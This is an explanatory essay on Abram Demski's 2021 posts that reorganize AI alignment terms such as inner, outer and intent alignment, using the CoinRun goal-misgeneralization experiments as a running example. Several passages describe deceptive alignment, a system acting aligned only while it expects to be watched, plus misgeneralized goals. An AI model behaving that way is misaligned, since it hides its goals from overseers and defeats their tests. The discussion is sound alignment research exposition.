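# Abram Demski's "Refactoring Alignment" Posts: Two Ways to Divide the AI Alignment Problem

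## Background: the terms Demski set out to reorganize

*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* and *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)* are linked posts about the vocabulary of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want. Abram Demski published them on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, on 22 and 26 July 2021. He had joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, to work on the theory of agents. He and Scott Garrabrant had also written *Embedded Agency*, which is about reasoning systems that have no sharp boundary with the world.

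Programmers refactor code when they rearrange it without changing what it does. Demski tried something similar with five terms: inner alignment, outer alignment, intent alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness. Researchers had developed these terms over the previous few years and used several of them in more than one sense.

MIRI calls this sort of work deconfusion. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), the institute's account of its research plans, defines it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." Soares gives the example of infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? The best mathematicians of 1700 had no coherent answer, but an ordinary twenty-year-old can have one today because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought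 alignment still lacked such concepts. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle," he wrote, and he thought nobody could yet name the alignment problem precisely. Demski quotes the same definition of deconfusion in *Deconfusion*, the Alignment Forum's reference page on the idea. He last updated that page four months before the two posts, so it is fair to judge them by that definition.

### One agent, several objectives

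Much of the confusion concerns what people mean by a trained system's "objective". A simple video game is enough to bring it out.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that its actions bring more reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. Training ran for 200 million time steps over 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

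The change in the coin's position is a distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later. Researchers call later situations outside the training range "off-distribution."

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the names for the objectives. The base objective is whatever training uses to score the system, here the reward for getting the coin. The behavioral objective is the one the system appears to pursue, judging by its behavior. More formally, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" fit the CoinRun agent's behavior equally well because both lead to the same spot, but once the coin moves, only "run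 to the right" fits.

A mesa-objective, by contrast, depends on the system's internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer; its designer did the optimizing. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*) and its internal objective the mesa-objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger distinguished the loss function used to train a model from the objective the model learns to follow internally.

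Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent has a mesa-objective. The network might search over plans, or it might have learned a set of reflexes that move the agent right. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

The researchers did look partway inside the agent. Their training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right, away from the position the critic rated highest. These results don't show that the critic's estimates amount to a mesa-objective, but the mismatch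 should discourage anyone hoping to read a system's goal off one of its internal parts.

The experiment also distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the agent dies or gets stuck, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it skillfully reaches the end of the level but misses the coin, its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second kind is potentially much worse, because an incompetent system causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

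The 2022 version of the paper turns this distinction into a formal test. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, and a trajectory τ is the record of what a policy does in an environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that trajectory averaged over goals an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over "devices", fixed rules with no goal behind them. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of "agent" to trajectories that headed efficiently for the goal's old location, and about 0.07 to trajectories that wandered at random until they hit a memorized path. The trajectories had been constructed to fit each type, so this result does little more than check that the formula behaves sensibly. The paper acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes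 intractable in large environments.

The CoinRun result has held up, though raw success rates can mislead. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed. A new method in the same paper reached 65.42%. More varied training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved generalization by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) later used the game to study agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

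### Hubinger's definitions

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) split alignment into two problems. Outer alignment meant closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment meant closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. People soon broadened "inner alignment" to cover any case where capabilities generalize but the objective does not, with or without a mesa-optimizer. CoinRun is an inner alignment failure in the broader sense, but nobody can say whether it is one in the original sense.

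In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) used a list of definitions and a diagram to try to settle what the terms mean. Several of the definitions refer to an "optimal policy", which is roughly what an agent would do if it never made mistakes.

- **Impact alignment:** the agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- **Intent alignment:** the optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans.
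- **Outer alignment:** all models that perform optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned.
- **Objective robustness:** the optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective.
- **Capability robustness:** the agent performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution.
- **Inner alignment:** the optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective.

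The arrows in the diagram are implications. Solve the subproblems and you have solved the problem above them, though not necessarily the other way round. There are three:

1. Inner alignment → objective robustness
2. Outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment
3. Intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

The argument for (1) is that a mesa-optimizer's behavior should reflect its mesa-objective, so if the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioral objective should be too. For (2), outer alignment ensures that the base objective measures what people care about, and objective robustness aligns the behavioral objective with it. For (3), an agent that has a good apparent goal and pursues it competently, even in new situations, will act well.

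Under this scheme, training a model to maximize paperclips is a failure of outer alignment, since no amount of data makes that a good objective. Deceptive alignment, where a system behaves as if aligned without robustly being so, is an inner alignment failure if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and otherwise a failure of objective robustness. Inner and outer alignment together give only intent alignment, not full alignment as a common shorthand implies, because a well-meaning system can still be incompetent off-distribution. Inner alignment is also not strictly necessary, since a system with no mesa-objective can be objective robust.

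Hubinger drew a second diagram, at first only in a footnote. It groups objective robustness and capability robustness under "robustness", which means performing well on the base objective even off-distribution. Outer alignment and robustness together then give impact alignment. He presented the two diagrams as equivalent, with the same definitions.

Hubinger revised the definitions as people discussed them. He had originally called an agent intent aligned if its behavioral objective was "aligned with humans", and a commenter asked what it takes for an objective to be aligned. Suppose a robot wants to beat you at chess. A weak robot would look for good moves, but a stronger one with the same objective might work out how to drug your tea. Hubinger responded by defining intent alignment in terms of outer alignment, but a commenter noticed that outer alignment was already defined in terms of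 intent alignment. Hubinger agreed and changed the wording again, to the version given above, which uses optimal policies.

That removed the circularity but left other problems. It was unclear which data "infinite data" covered. Hubinger meant every input the model is ever actually given, in deployment as well as training, and he conceded that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where the reward function is not well defined over the whole world. Another reader challenged implication (3) with the case of a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds an unaligned AI. The researcher's apparent objective is fine but the result is a catastrophe, so the researcher must lack capability robustness, though it is hard to say in what sense. The definition does not seem to help here, because "performs well" sets no threshold, and the implication holds only if the threshold is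 high enough to rule out catastrophic mistakes.

### Two diagrams, two approaches

On 23 June 2021, a month before Demski's posts, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco of the CoinRun team published a discussion of the terminology alongside a write-up of their experiments. They argued that Hubinger's two diagrams reflect two approaches to alignment, and that people define the shared terms differently depending on which approach they take.

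Koch and Langosco called Hubinger's approach objective-focused. It divides alignment into specifying the right goals and getting the model to adopt them. Their main objection was that it relies on the behavioral objective. If perfect inverse reinforcement learning assumes that whatever a system does is optimal, the objective it recovers is the system's policy written in another form. Every system then performs perfectly on its own behavioral objective, and capability robustness can never fail. If the method instead corrects for a system's errors, someone has to distinguish errors from strange preferences, and nobody knows how to do that in general. Restricting the evidence to a finite set of observations doesn't help either, because many objectives will fit, as many did with the CoinRun agent's behavior in training.

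Koch and Langosco credited the generalization-focused approach to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who also wrote the Alignment Newsletter. In this approach, an objective function is outer aligned if it produces the wanted behavior on the training distribution, and the model is robust if it then generalizes acceptably. The model's objective is no longer the organizing idea. Koch and Langosco's practical reason for narrowing outer alignment in this way was that developers can only check behavior on situations they have, and that how the base objective *would have* scored other situations has no effect on the trained model. But under these definitions, the robustness diagram is no longer equivalent to the original, however its boxes are labeled.

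They kept objective robustness and capability robustness separate but admitted that the line between them is blurry. For example, the CoinRun agent could be said to have failed to learn the *capability* of pursuing coins. They thought it more natural to say that it had learned to get around levels but had the wrong objective, and they placed real failures on a spectrum between the two. A commenter wondered whether every capability failure could also be redescribed as an objective failure.

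Koch and Langosco called their results "objective robustness" failures, partly to avoid implying that they had demonstrated mesa-optimization. They were dissatisfied with the term, though, and asked the community to reopen the discussion of terminology. In their paper, they later replaced it with "goal misgeneralization", at Shah's suggestion.

In his newsletter summary of the discussion, Shah described the generalization-focused problem as first getting the behavior we want on the training distribution, then ensuring that the model never behaves catastrophically on any input. He said he strongly preferred this framing, but warned readers not to count his preference as independent evidence, since Koch and Langosco had taken their description of it partly from his talks and comments.

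Demski kept switching between two readings of "intent alignment", one based on what a system does and the other on what it is internally aiming at. He wanted to see whether the two diagrams could be merged.

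## Two routes to alignment on one graph

In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski traced his confusion to the word "intent". Hubinger had defined intent alignment by the behavioral objective, which people infer from what a system does. This definition makes intent alignment entirely, or almost entirely, a matter of the system's effects on the world. Impact alignment already is, so it was unclear why both concepts were needed.

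Hubinger answers that a system that makes mistakes can be intent aligned without being impact aligned, like a clumsy robot that keeps spilling the tea it is trying to serve. But then someone has to decide which spills are mistakes, and Koch and Langosco had already argued that nobody knows how to do this from behavior alone.

Ordinary usage also supports Demski. He wanted to stay true to the usage of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had in mind an AI that is *trying* to do what its operator wants. In the forum thread *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, one contributor contrasts intent alignment with "outcome alignment", in which the AI's causal effects match what is good. This contrast is hard to maintain if people infer intentions from effects.

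Demski's other complaint was about teaching. In Hubinger's main diagram, outer alignment is paired with objective robustness, and inner alignment sits one level below, as one way of getting objective robustness. Demski dreaded explaining this to beginners, and he himself kept thinking of inner and outer alignment as a pair. But he thought the extra level brought out Hubinger's assumption that the worst catastrophes come from wrong objectives rather than blunders.

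Demski proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective, so that a system is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its mesa-objective would be impact aligned with humans. Inner and outer alignment then lead directly to intent alignment, provided the system has a mesa-objective. Capability robustness no longer fits beside intent alignment because it concerns the behavioral objective. Demski therefore introduced inner robustness, which means that the system stays good at pursuing its mesa-objective off-distribution. Objective robustness dropped out of this hierarchy, which he called "a bit of a shame", but he kept it in a separate hierarchy for the generalization-focused approach.

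One commenter strongly supported inner robustness. Suppose an agent's behavior so far fits several objectives, and you test how well it pursues one of them in new situations. If it does badly, it may be incompetent, or it may never have had that objective. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that misses a relocated coin has shown poor coin-collecting skills only if it was trying to get the coin.

The same commenter later decided that the definitions behind this argument were backwards. The commenter had originally defined the mesa-objective as whatever fits the agent's behavior in every possible environment, and the behavioral objective as whatever fits its behavior in a limited set of tests. But a mesa-optimizer can act against its own mesa-objective, as people do when they aim at happiness and do things that don't bring it. Swapping the definitions makes the behavioral objective the stable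 one, which weakens this case for inner robustness. You still can't call a failure incompetence until you know what the agent was trying to do.

### The graph

In his second post, four days later, Demski put both hierarchies on one and-or graph, a diagram in which a goal can have alternative sets of subgoals, and achieving every subgoal in any one set is enough to achieve the goal. He first overlaid Hubinger's two diagrams. In that version, both routes needed outer alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness, and differed only in which of these they grouped together. Demski thought this was wrong because people on the two routes define some of the terms differently, so his revised graph has nine properties.

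Behavioral alignment, his name for impact alignment, is at the top. The objective-focused route reaches it in two steps:

- Inner alignment + outer alignment → intent alignment
- Intent alignment + inner robustness → behavioral alignment

So does the generalization-focused route:

- Capability robustness + objective robustness → robustness
- Robustness + on-distribution alignment → behavioral alignment

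The table gives Demski's definitions and applies them to the CoinRun agent, assuming its designers wanted it only to get the coin.

| Property | Meaning | The CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral alignment | What the system actually does is aligned with humans | Fails once the coin moves |
| Outer alignment | The base objective is aligned with humans | Holds: the reward comes from the coin, wherever it is |
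| Inner alignment | The system has a mesa-objective, and it is aligned with the base objective | Unknown |
| Intent alignment | The system has a mesa-objective, and it is aligned with humans | Unknown |
| Inner robustness | The system stays good at pursuing its mesa-objective off-distribution | Unknown |
| On-distribution alignment | The base objective and the trained behavior are aligned with humans on the training distribution | Holds |
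| Capability robustness | The system stays good at pursuing its behavioral objective off-distribution | Holds, if that objective is "run to the right" |
| Objective robustness | The behavioral objective stays aligned with the base objective off-distribution | Fails |
| Robustness | The system performs well on the base objective in a wide range of circumstances | Fails |

The three unknown properties all require a mesa-objective, so an agent without one lacks them by definition. If the agent's mesa-objective is "run to the right", it is inner robust but neither inner aligned nor intent aligned. The agent could also have the right goal, getting the coin, but bad beliefs. For example, it may have learned that coins are always at the far end and not recognize one anywhere else. In that case it is inner aligned and intent aligned but not inner robust. This last possibility seems unlikely for an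 agent that runs past coins in plain view, but watching it play can't rule it out.

### Testing the steps

The graph shows which subgoals are enough for alignment, but not which are necessary. A later post, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that capturing what people want very closely in a loss function seems harder than the entire alignment problem. It also argues that this is unnecessary, because a loss function doesn't have to mirror what people want from a system in order to shape it. If so, inner and outer alignment could together be enough for intent alignment and still be a bad way to pursue it.

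Demski argues that alignment is transitive, so if the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, and the base objective with humans, then the mesa-objective is aligned with humans. This argument would certainly be valid if "aligned" meant "equal", but it can't mean that. As Demski points out, an aligned robot shouldn't want to drink coffee, even though people do.

Looser relations can hold for each of the two links but fail for the whole chain. Suppose two objectives count as aligned if they agree on what to do in at least 95 situations out of 100. The mesa-objective may then differ from the base objective in 5 situations, and the base objective may differ from what people want in another 5. If these are ten different situations, the mesa-objective matches what people want in only 90, which is below the threshold. In general, if the links have disagreement rates *a* and *b*, the mesa-objective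 is guaranteed to match what people want in only a fraction 1 − (*a* + *b*) of situations.

Requiring 97.5% agreement on each of the two links would guarantee 95% overall, but the rate of agreement would still depend on the mix of situations. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which an agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. The objectives "collect keys" and "open chests" had not changed, but they agreed much less once keys were plentiful. Similarly, two links that look good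 in training can both be much weaker in other situations.

The step also fails under Hubinger's more exact wording. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines outer alignment as a condition on models that perform *optimally* on the base objective. Inner alignment, on a natural reading, requires only that the optimal policy for the mesa-objective do nothing bad by the standards of the base objective. That policy may still not be optimal for the base objective, in which case outer alignment guarantees nothing about it. Demski thought Hubinger's wording was more useful than his own unqualified "aligned", but he wasn't confident in the details. He wanted very good policies to be safe too, because training rarely finds the best one.

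The objective-focused route then goes from intent alignment and inner robustness to behavioral alignment. Demski reasons that a system must behave well if it has good intentions and reliably achieves them. The objection about the unwitting AI researcher, which a reader had made to Hubinger's version, applies here with little change. In the adapted version, an AI does AI research with the mesa-objective of producing research that benefits people, and it is good at this in both familiar and unfamiliar fields. In one of its projects, it unknowingly creates a dangerous system. The AI is intent aligned and seems to be inner robust, but its behavior is disastrous.

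Demski's definitions at least let us describe what went wrong. The research agent failed by the standards of its own goal, so we can deny that it was inner robust. But Demski's version lacks a threshold, just as Hubinger's does. If inner robustness excludes every catastrophic mistake, the step holds, but then much of the difficulty of alignment lies in achieving inner robustness.

On the generalization-focused route, a system performs well on the base objective if it performs well on its behavioral objective and that objective stays aligned with the base objective. The arithmetic about imperfect agreement applies here too. The line between capability failures and objective failures is blurry, but this step requires both kinds of robustness, so a failure blocks it however people classify it.

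The inference from robustness and on-distribution alignment to behavioral alignment is weaker, at least with the definitions in the table. Suppose that Langosco and colleagues had wanted the agent to get the coin but had rewarded it for touching the end wall. The coin is next to the wall in training, so the agent would have behaved as they wanted there and been aligned on-distribution. If it then reached the wall in every new level, it would also be robust, because robustness means performing well on the base objective. But it would run past any coin that wasn't on its way, which isn't what they wanted.

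Demski summarizes the step by saying that a system that performs well in training and generalizes well will perform well in general. But the meaning of "well" changes. In training, the base objective matches what the designers want, so either can serve as the standard. Off-distribution, the two can differ, and robustness is measured against the base objective. Full outer alignment would close this gap, but the route would then lose one of its advantages, that the base objective only has to be right in training. Demski later loosened the definition of objective robustness, partly because of this dependence on the base objective.

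### Why the halves don't mix

A commenter asked why the graph had no line to behavioral alignment from the combination of intent alignment and robustness, which look like the best parts of both routes. Demski replied that a model could have a mesa-objective that is good for people but be terrible at achieving it, while being extremely good at achieving something else. Robustness concerns the base objective, and intent alignment concerns whether the mesa-objective matches what people want. Neither requires the base objective to be good. Demski compared the combination to having a vending machine that can supply anything and a careful wish on a slip of paper, and putting the slip in the coin slot.

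He still thought that anyone who had the technology for both would be in a pretty good position. The commenter suggested adding a tenth property, a mechanism to ensure that if a robust system arrives first, it defers to intent alignment when that arrives. The commenter worried that the owner of a robust system could use it selfishly, and that the system might then prevent a better plan from taking over.

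The system in Demski's counterexample is strange because it pursues its own goal badly but reliably achieves something else. If such systems don't occur, the combination nearly works. Good performance on the base objective would show that the system is competent at pursuing its own goal, and intent alignment would ensure that the goal is good. Demski also thought such a system would be odd, and the links he drew between the two routes depend on that judgment.

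### Almost the same properties

Double-headed arrows on the graph join three pairs of properties. Demski calls each pair a pseudo-equivalence, because the two properties imply each other only under extra assumptions.

Inner robustness implies capability robustness, because a system that reliably achieves its mesa-objective is reliably good at something. The reverse implication requires a degree of agency, since a system could in principle be good at something other than its internal goal. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent's critic and its actor suggests how this might look. If the critic's ratings were the agent's mesa-objective, the agent would be capability robust at moving right without being inner robust. The ratings probably aren't its mesa-objective, because the critic helps train the actor and doesn't choose moves afterwards. But a more advanced system might have a real internal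 goal and habits that don't serve it.

**Inner alignment and objective robustness.** Hubinger's argument that inner alignment implies objective robustness requires an agent capable enough for its behavior to reflect its mesa-objective, even in new situations. Demski also argues the converse, that if a system with enough agency acts in line with the base objective in a broad variety of circumstances, it "surely" doesn't have a misaligned goal. "Surely" seems too strong, because a deceptively aligned system that behaves well because it expects people to be watching could pass a very broad range of tests and still have the wrong goal.

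Demski says that outer alignment trivially implies on-distribution alignment. This is true of the base objective, since an objective that is good everywhere is also good in training. But on-distribution alignment also covers the trained system's behavior, so the implication holds only if training succeeds. Demski acknowledges that the reverse implication fails. He joins the two anyway because, in AI built by roughly today's methods, the base objective affects the finished system only through training.

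In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards would have been identical whether the designers had "reach the yellow thing" or "reach the line" in mind. At most one of those objectives is what the designers wanted, so the two objectives differ in outer alignment. Yet training on either one would have produced the same agent, with the same preference for yellow.

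If you treat each pair as a single property, the nine-part graph shrinks to something much like the one Demski started with. He summarized the result in a table and suggested that it might be easier to remember:

| | Objective-focused approach | Generalization-focused approach |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | The base objective is aligned with humans | The base objective is aligned with humans on the training distribution |
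| Inner | A mesa-objective exists and is aligned with the base objective | A robust behavioral objective exists and is aligned with the base objective |
| Capabilities | High performance on the mesa-objective in a broad variety of situations | High performance on the behavioral objective in a broad variety of situations |
| Grouping | (outer + inner) + capabilities | outer + (inner + capabilities) |

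The brackets matter mainly if a team stops before finishing the work. If it has completed only the bracketed part of the objective-focused route, it has a system with good goals that may be very bad at achieving them. The bracketed part of the other route produces a system that reliably does what its base objective rewards, which I think would be dangerous if that objective is wrong.

The shorter table also does not show the conditions it depends on. Two of the three pseudo-equivalences make sense only for a system with a mesa-objective. For the CoinRun agent, the "inner" entry on the right is false, and nobody knows what to put on the left.

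## What each route assumes about goals and generalization

Every subgoal on the objective-focused route except outer alignment refers to a mesa-objective, so the route can't help with a system that doesn't have one. The generalization-focused route doesn't assume a mesa-objective, but it does assume that good behavior in training will carry over to situations where nobody has scored the system. Commenters challenged the first assumption, and Demski himself found a problem with the second.

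### Do trained systems have mesa-objectives?

Demski noticed that his objective-focused route was narrower than the views of the people who favor it. Many of them would say they had solved inner alignment if they could reliably build systems with no inner optimizer, but such systems aren't inner aligned by his definition. He considered counting every system without a mesa-objective as inner aligned, but that would include "a lot of dumb things". A system that only carries out tasks might still fit the route, because it could have a short-sighted mesa-objective such as doing what the user says. Inner alignment would then include keeping that objective short-sighted.

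A forum user called jbkjr raised a more basic objection, doubting that Hubinger and colleagues' definitions of mesa-optimizers and their objectives fit human beings. If acting intentionally requires a mesa-objective in the strict sense, people can't act intentionally. jbkjr wanted a notion of intent that also covers messier cases, where several competing drives, heuristics and proxies determine what a system does. (*All of jbkjr's Comments + Replies* collects this user's side of the debate. jbkjr was probably Jack Koch of the CoinRun team, since another commenter credits one of jbkjr's phrases to "Jack".)

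According to jbkjr, neither Rohin Shah nor jbkjr expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. This surprised another commenter, Evan R. Murphy, because Shah had argued two years earlier that if deep learning produced human-level AI, it would do so by creating a new optimizing system. The two positions are compatible. Shah's earlier argument did not specify what the inner system would optimize for, and he had suggested that people might be able to redirect it with instructions. In the discussion of *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, he did not object to the term "mesa-objective" if it just means whatever the system is trying to do. He doubted that real systems contain a simple utility function that they maximize, or a particular neuron whose output is the goal.

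Demski answered that behavioral objectives have much the same problem. Both kinds of objective summarize a policy by a function that it optimizes, and they differ only in whether the system "thinks explicitly in those terms." He also had little confidence in utility functions. He preferred a picture in which a mind assigns expected values to events and keeps adjusting them to fit one another and its experience. In this picture, there is no sharp line between what the mind wants as an end and what it wants as a means. A value is closer to being a final goal if the mind holds it fixed and adjusts other values around it.

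He also offered a looser definition of "mesa-objective" that doesn't require a search process. If we studied a neural network for long enough, we could point to the parts that represent its goals, much as we can point to reward and motivation systems in the human brain. Researchers could test this by checking whether interfering with those parts changes the goals the network appears to pursue.

The test isn't enough by itself. If you damage the part of a game-playing network that recognizes coins, the agent stops collecting them, so its apparent objective has changed. But you may have removed its ability to see coins and left its desire for them intact, so you would still have to separate goals from beliefs. jbkjr thought the definition sounded reasonable but had a different concern, that there might be no single part of a network that the rest of it serves. Still, jbkjr didn't want to rely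 on behavior alone, because a deceptive model looks just like an honest one in training, and thought that understanding a system's goals from the inside was one of the best ways to predict what it would do in new situations. Demski said he was similarly conflicted, and that both routes looked "a bit doomed" to him.

### Finding an objective by experiment

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI and the commenter who had supported inner robustness, tried to avoid these difficulties by defining objectives through experiments. He had at first defined the mesa-objective as whatever fits an agent's behavior in every possible environment. To find it, an experimenter would divide the world into an agent and an environment, place the agent in every environment that the laws of physics allow, and record what it does in each.

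Harris took this setting from a paper by Amin and Singh on inverse reinforcement learning. The agent has a policy π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The environment has dynamics p(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that this action leads to state *s′*. An "omnipotent experimenter" can change the dynamics at will and see what policy the agent follows each time. Harris reports a proof that this experimenter can recover the agent's reward function *R* up to an affine transformation, which means ruling out every reward function except those of the form α*R* + β, where α is positive.

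A toy case suggests why changing the environment helps so much. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. Watching it choose between pairs of fruit reveals the order of its preferences but not their strength. Now build environments in which one action always yields a banana, and another yields an apple with probability *q* and a cherry otherwise. If the agent switches to the gamble when *q* passes 0.7, then

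*R*(banana) = 0.7 × *R*(apple) + 0.3 × *R*(cherry).

If we set the apple's reward to 1 and the cherry's to 0, the banana's must be 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice of scale on a thermometer, and α and β represent this freedom.

Harris gave three caveats: the states and actions must be the same in every environment, the proof covers only finite sets of them, and the agent's policy must be optimal. The third is the biggest problem for Demski's purposes, because an agent that always acts optimally never fails at its own objective and so is inner robust by assumption. The theorem therefore can't help anyone tell a bad goal from incompetent pursuit of a good one, and making that distinction was the reason for a separate concept of inner robustness.

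After Harris swapped his definitions, a mesa-objective only had to fit an agent's behavior in some subset of situations. A complete set of experiments might then show that the only reward function consistent with everything the agent does is a constant one, under which every action is equally good. That could mean either that the agent never pursues anything coherently or that it coherently pursues different goals in different situations. Harris concluded that it is wrong to talk about "the" mesa-objective of a system without saying which situations it applies to.

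This revision fits jbkjr's messy middle cases better, but it makes inner robustness harder to interpret. If a system does badly at its mesa-objective in a new situation, it may be incompetent there or it may have switched to another goal. The revised definition is also still about behavior, so it would assign the same mesa-objective to a system that searches over plans and to a set of reflexes that produces the same actions. The original concept was meant to distinguish the two.

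Harris and jbkjr also disagreed about whether the experiment makes sense. Putting "the same agent" in different environments assumes a boundary between agent and environment, and jbkjr argued that such boundaries exist only in our models of the world. Harris agreed that any boundary is arbitrary but thought we need one to answer the question "the mesa-objective of what?"

Demski, who had written about agents with no sharp boundary between themselves and their environment, thought that theories relying heavily on such a boundary tend to be fragile. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI can't predict its own future actions the way it predicts everything else, so it has to plan them separately, which forces an arbitrary limit on how far ahead it plans. But he conceded that people who talk about mesa-objectives already assume some boundary,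 and that the assumption seems unproblematic in training, where developers control both the agent and its environment.

For present-day networks, the number of environments looks like the bigger obstacle. Developers can copy a network's weights and run it in many simulated environments, but not in all possible ones. As an alternative, jbkjr suggested using a limited "perturbation set" of environments and defining the mesa-objective in terms of the model's internal features. Demski didn't trust any such set to include the changes that would matter in the real world. He suspected that anyone who could say what the set must contain would understand the problem well enough to frame it very differently.

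### What settles behavior outside training?

Demski saw two advantages in the generalization-focused route. It might succeed without anyone defining an inner optimizer or finding a mesa-objective, and it could build on statistical learning theory, where researchers have long studied when performance on training data carries over to new data.

The problem he found is in his first definition of objective robustness, which required the behavioral objective to stay aligned with the base objective off-distribution. Two base objectives that give identical scores throughout training produce the same system, as with the yellow line in the maze. If they require incompatible behavior in a new situation, the system can satisfy at most one of them there. Whether the system has objective robustness then depends on which objective the designers wrote down, even though their choice had no effect on the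 system.

Something other than the base objective must settle what the system does there. Demski gave two possible responses:

1. Try to make the right generalization the one that training finds, by providing enough data, suitable inductive biases, or both. (An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.)
2. Use inner alignment to supply the missing information. If researchers could give a system the right mesa-objective, it would tell the system what to do in new situations.

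The second response brings mesa-objectives back into the route that was attractive because it could do without them. Demski preferred to stay agnostic about whether mesa-objectives were unavoidable. Shah wasn't keen on this response either, because he didn't expect mesa-objectives of the relevant kind to exist.

Shah therefore worked on the first response, and began by narrowing the task. A system needs to behave well only in situations that actually occur, and perhaps only until its developers retrain it, which limits how far its circumstances can drift from its training. Within those limits, he hoped for a better theory of why neural networks generalize. He also suggested tools for seeing what happens inside a network, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. Developers could also train several models and act only when all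 of them agree, or give one model a veto over another's actions. Later in the exchange, he added that by far the best approach was to fine-tune with a reward that reflects what people want.

These measures would probably reduce failures, but none of them fully solves the problem. Models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, which a vote won't reveal. Retraining comes too late if the system does something irreversible first. Shah admitted that his proposals gave no formal guarantee, but he thought a literal guarantee was hopeless. It is hard even to define "all situations" without including worlds contrived to defeat any given learner.

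### From correct to acceptable

The exchange convinced Demski that his definition of objective robustness didn't represent Shah's approach. Vetoes and adversarial training make a system less likely to do something terrible, but they don't make it do what the base objective would have rewarded in every new situation. Demski therefore redefined the term to mean that the behavioral objective *generalizes acceptably*, and Shah strongly agreed.

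Demski deliberately left "acceptable" open, but set two conditions. First, we should be happy with a model if we know that it performs well on average in training and acceptably in general. Second, acceptable generalization should be less demanding than exactly correct generalization, and ideally easier to achieve. The definition therefore has to rule out enough that a model meeting it won't do something we would regret, but not so much that meeting it is as hard as generalizing correctly.

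The change closes the hole because the system's behavior in new situations is no longer judged against a base objective it has never encountered there. But it also makes the resulting alignment weaker. Demski described the objective-focused route as aiming for systems that robustly pursue aligned goals, and the revised generalization-focused route as guaranteeing only that the system won't do something terrible. He found this guarantee very reasonable.

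It also breaks the step in his graph from capability robustness and objective robustness to robustness, because robustness still requires good performance on the base objective. A delivery robot that reaches an unfamiliar street might skillfully park itself out of everyone's way. It would be competent at what it appears to be doing, and its behavior would be acceptable, but it wouldn't have delivered anything. Weakening "robustness" to mean acceptable performance in new situations would repair the step. Demski mentioned that the graph could have split definitions of robustness, but didn't think this would be particularly useful.

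Demski also questioned whether Shah could define "acceptable" without relying on intent. Shah had proposed judging why a model does things as well as what it does. Demski thought this would take nearly the same "magic transparency tech" as finding a mesa-objective, plus a way to decide which reasoning is acceptable. Shah replied that he wasn't trying to avoid intent and was happy for "acceptable" to mean "trying to do what we want". He thought a mesa-objective in the usual sense has to apply to every input, while developers can require acceptability only on inputs that are reasonably likely to occur.

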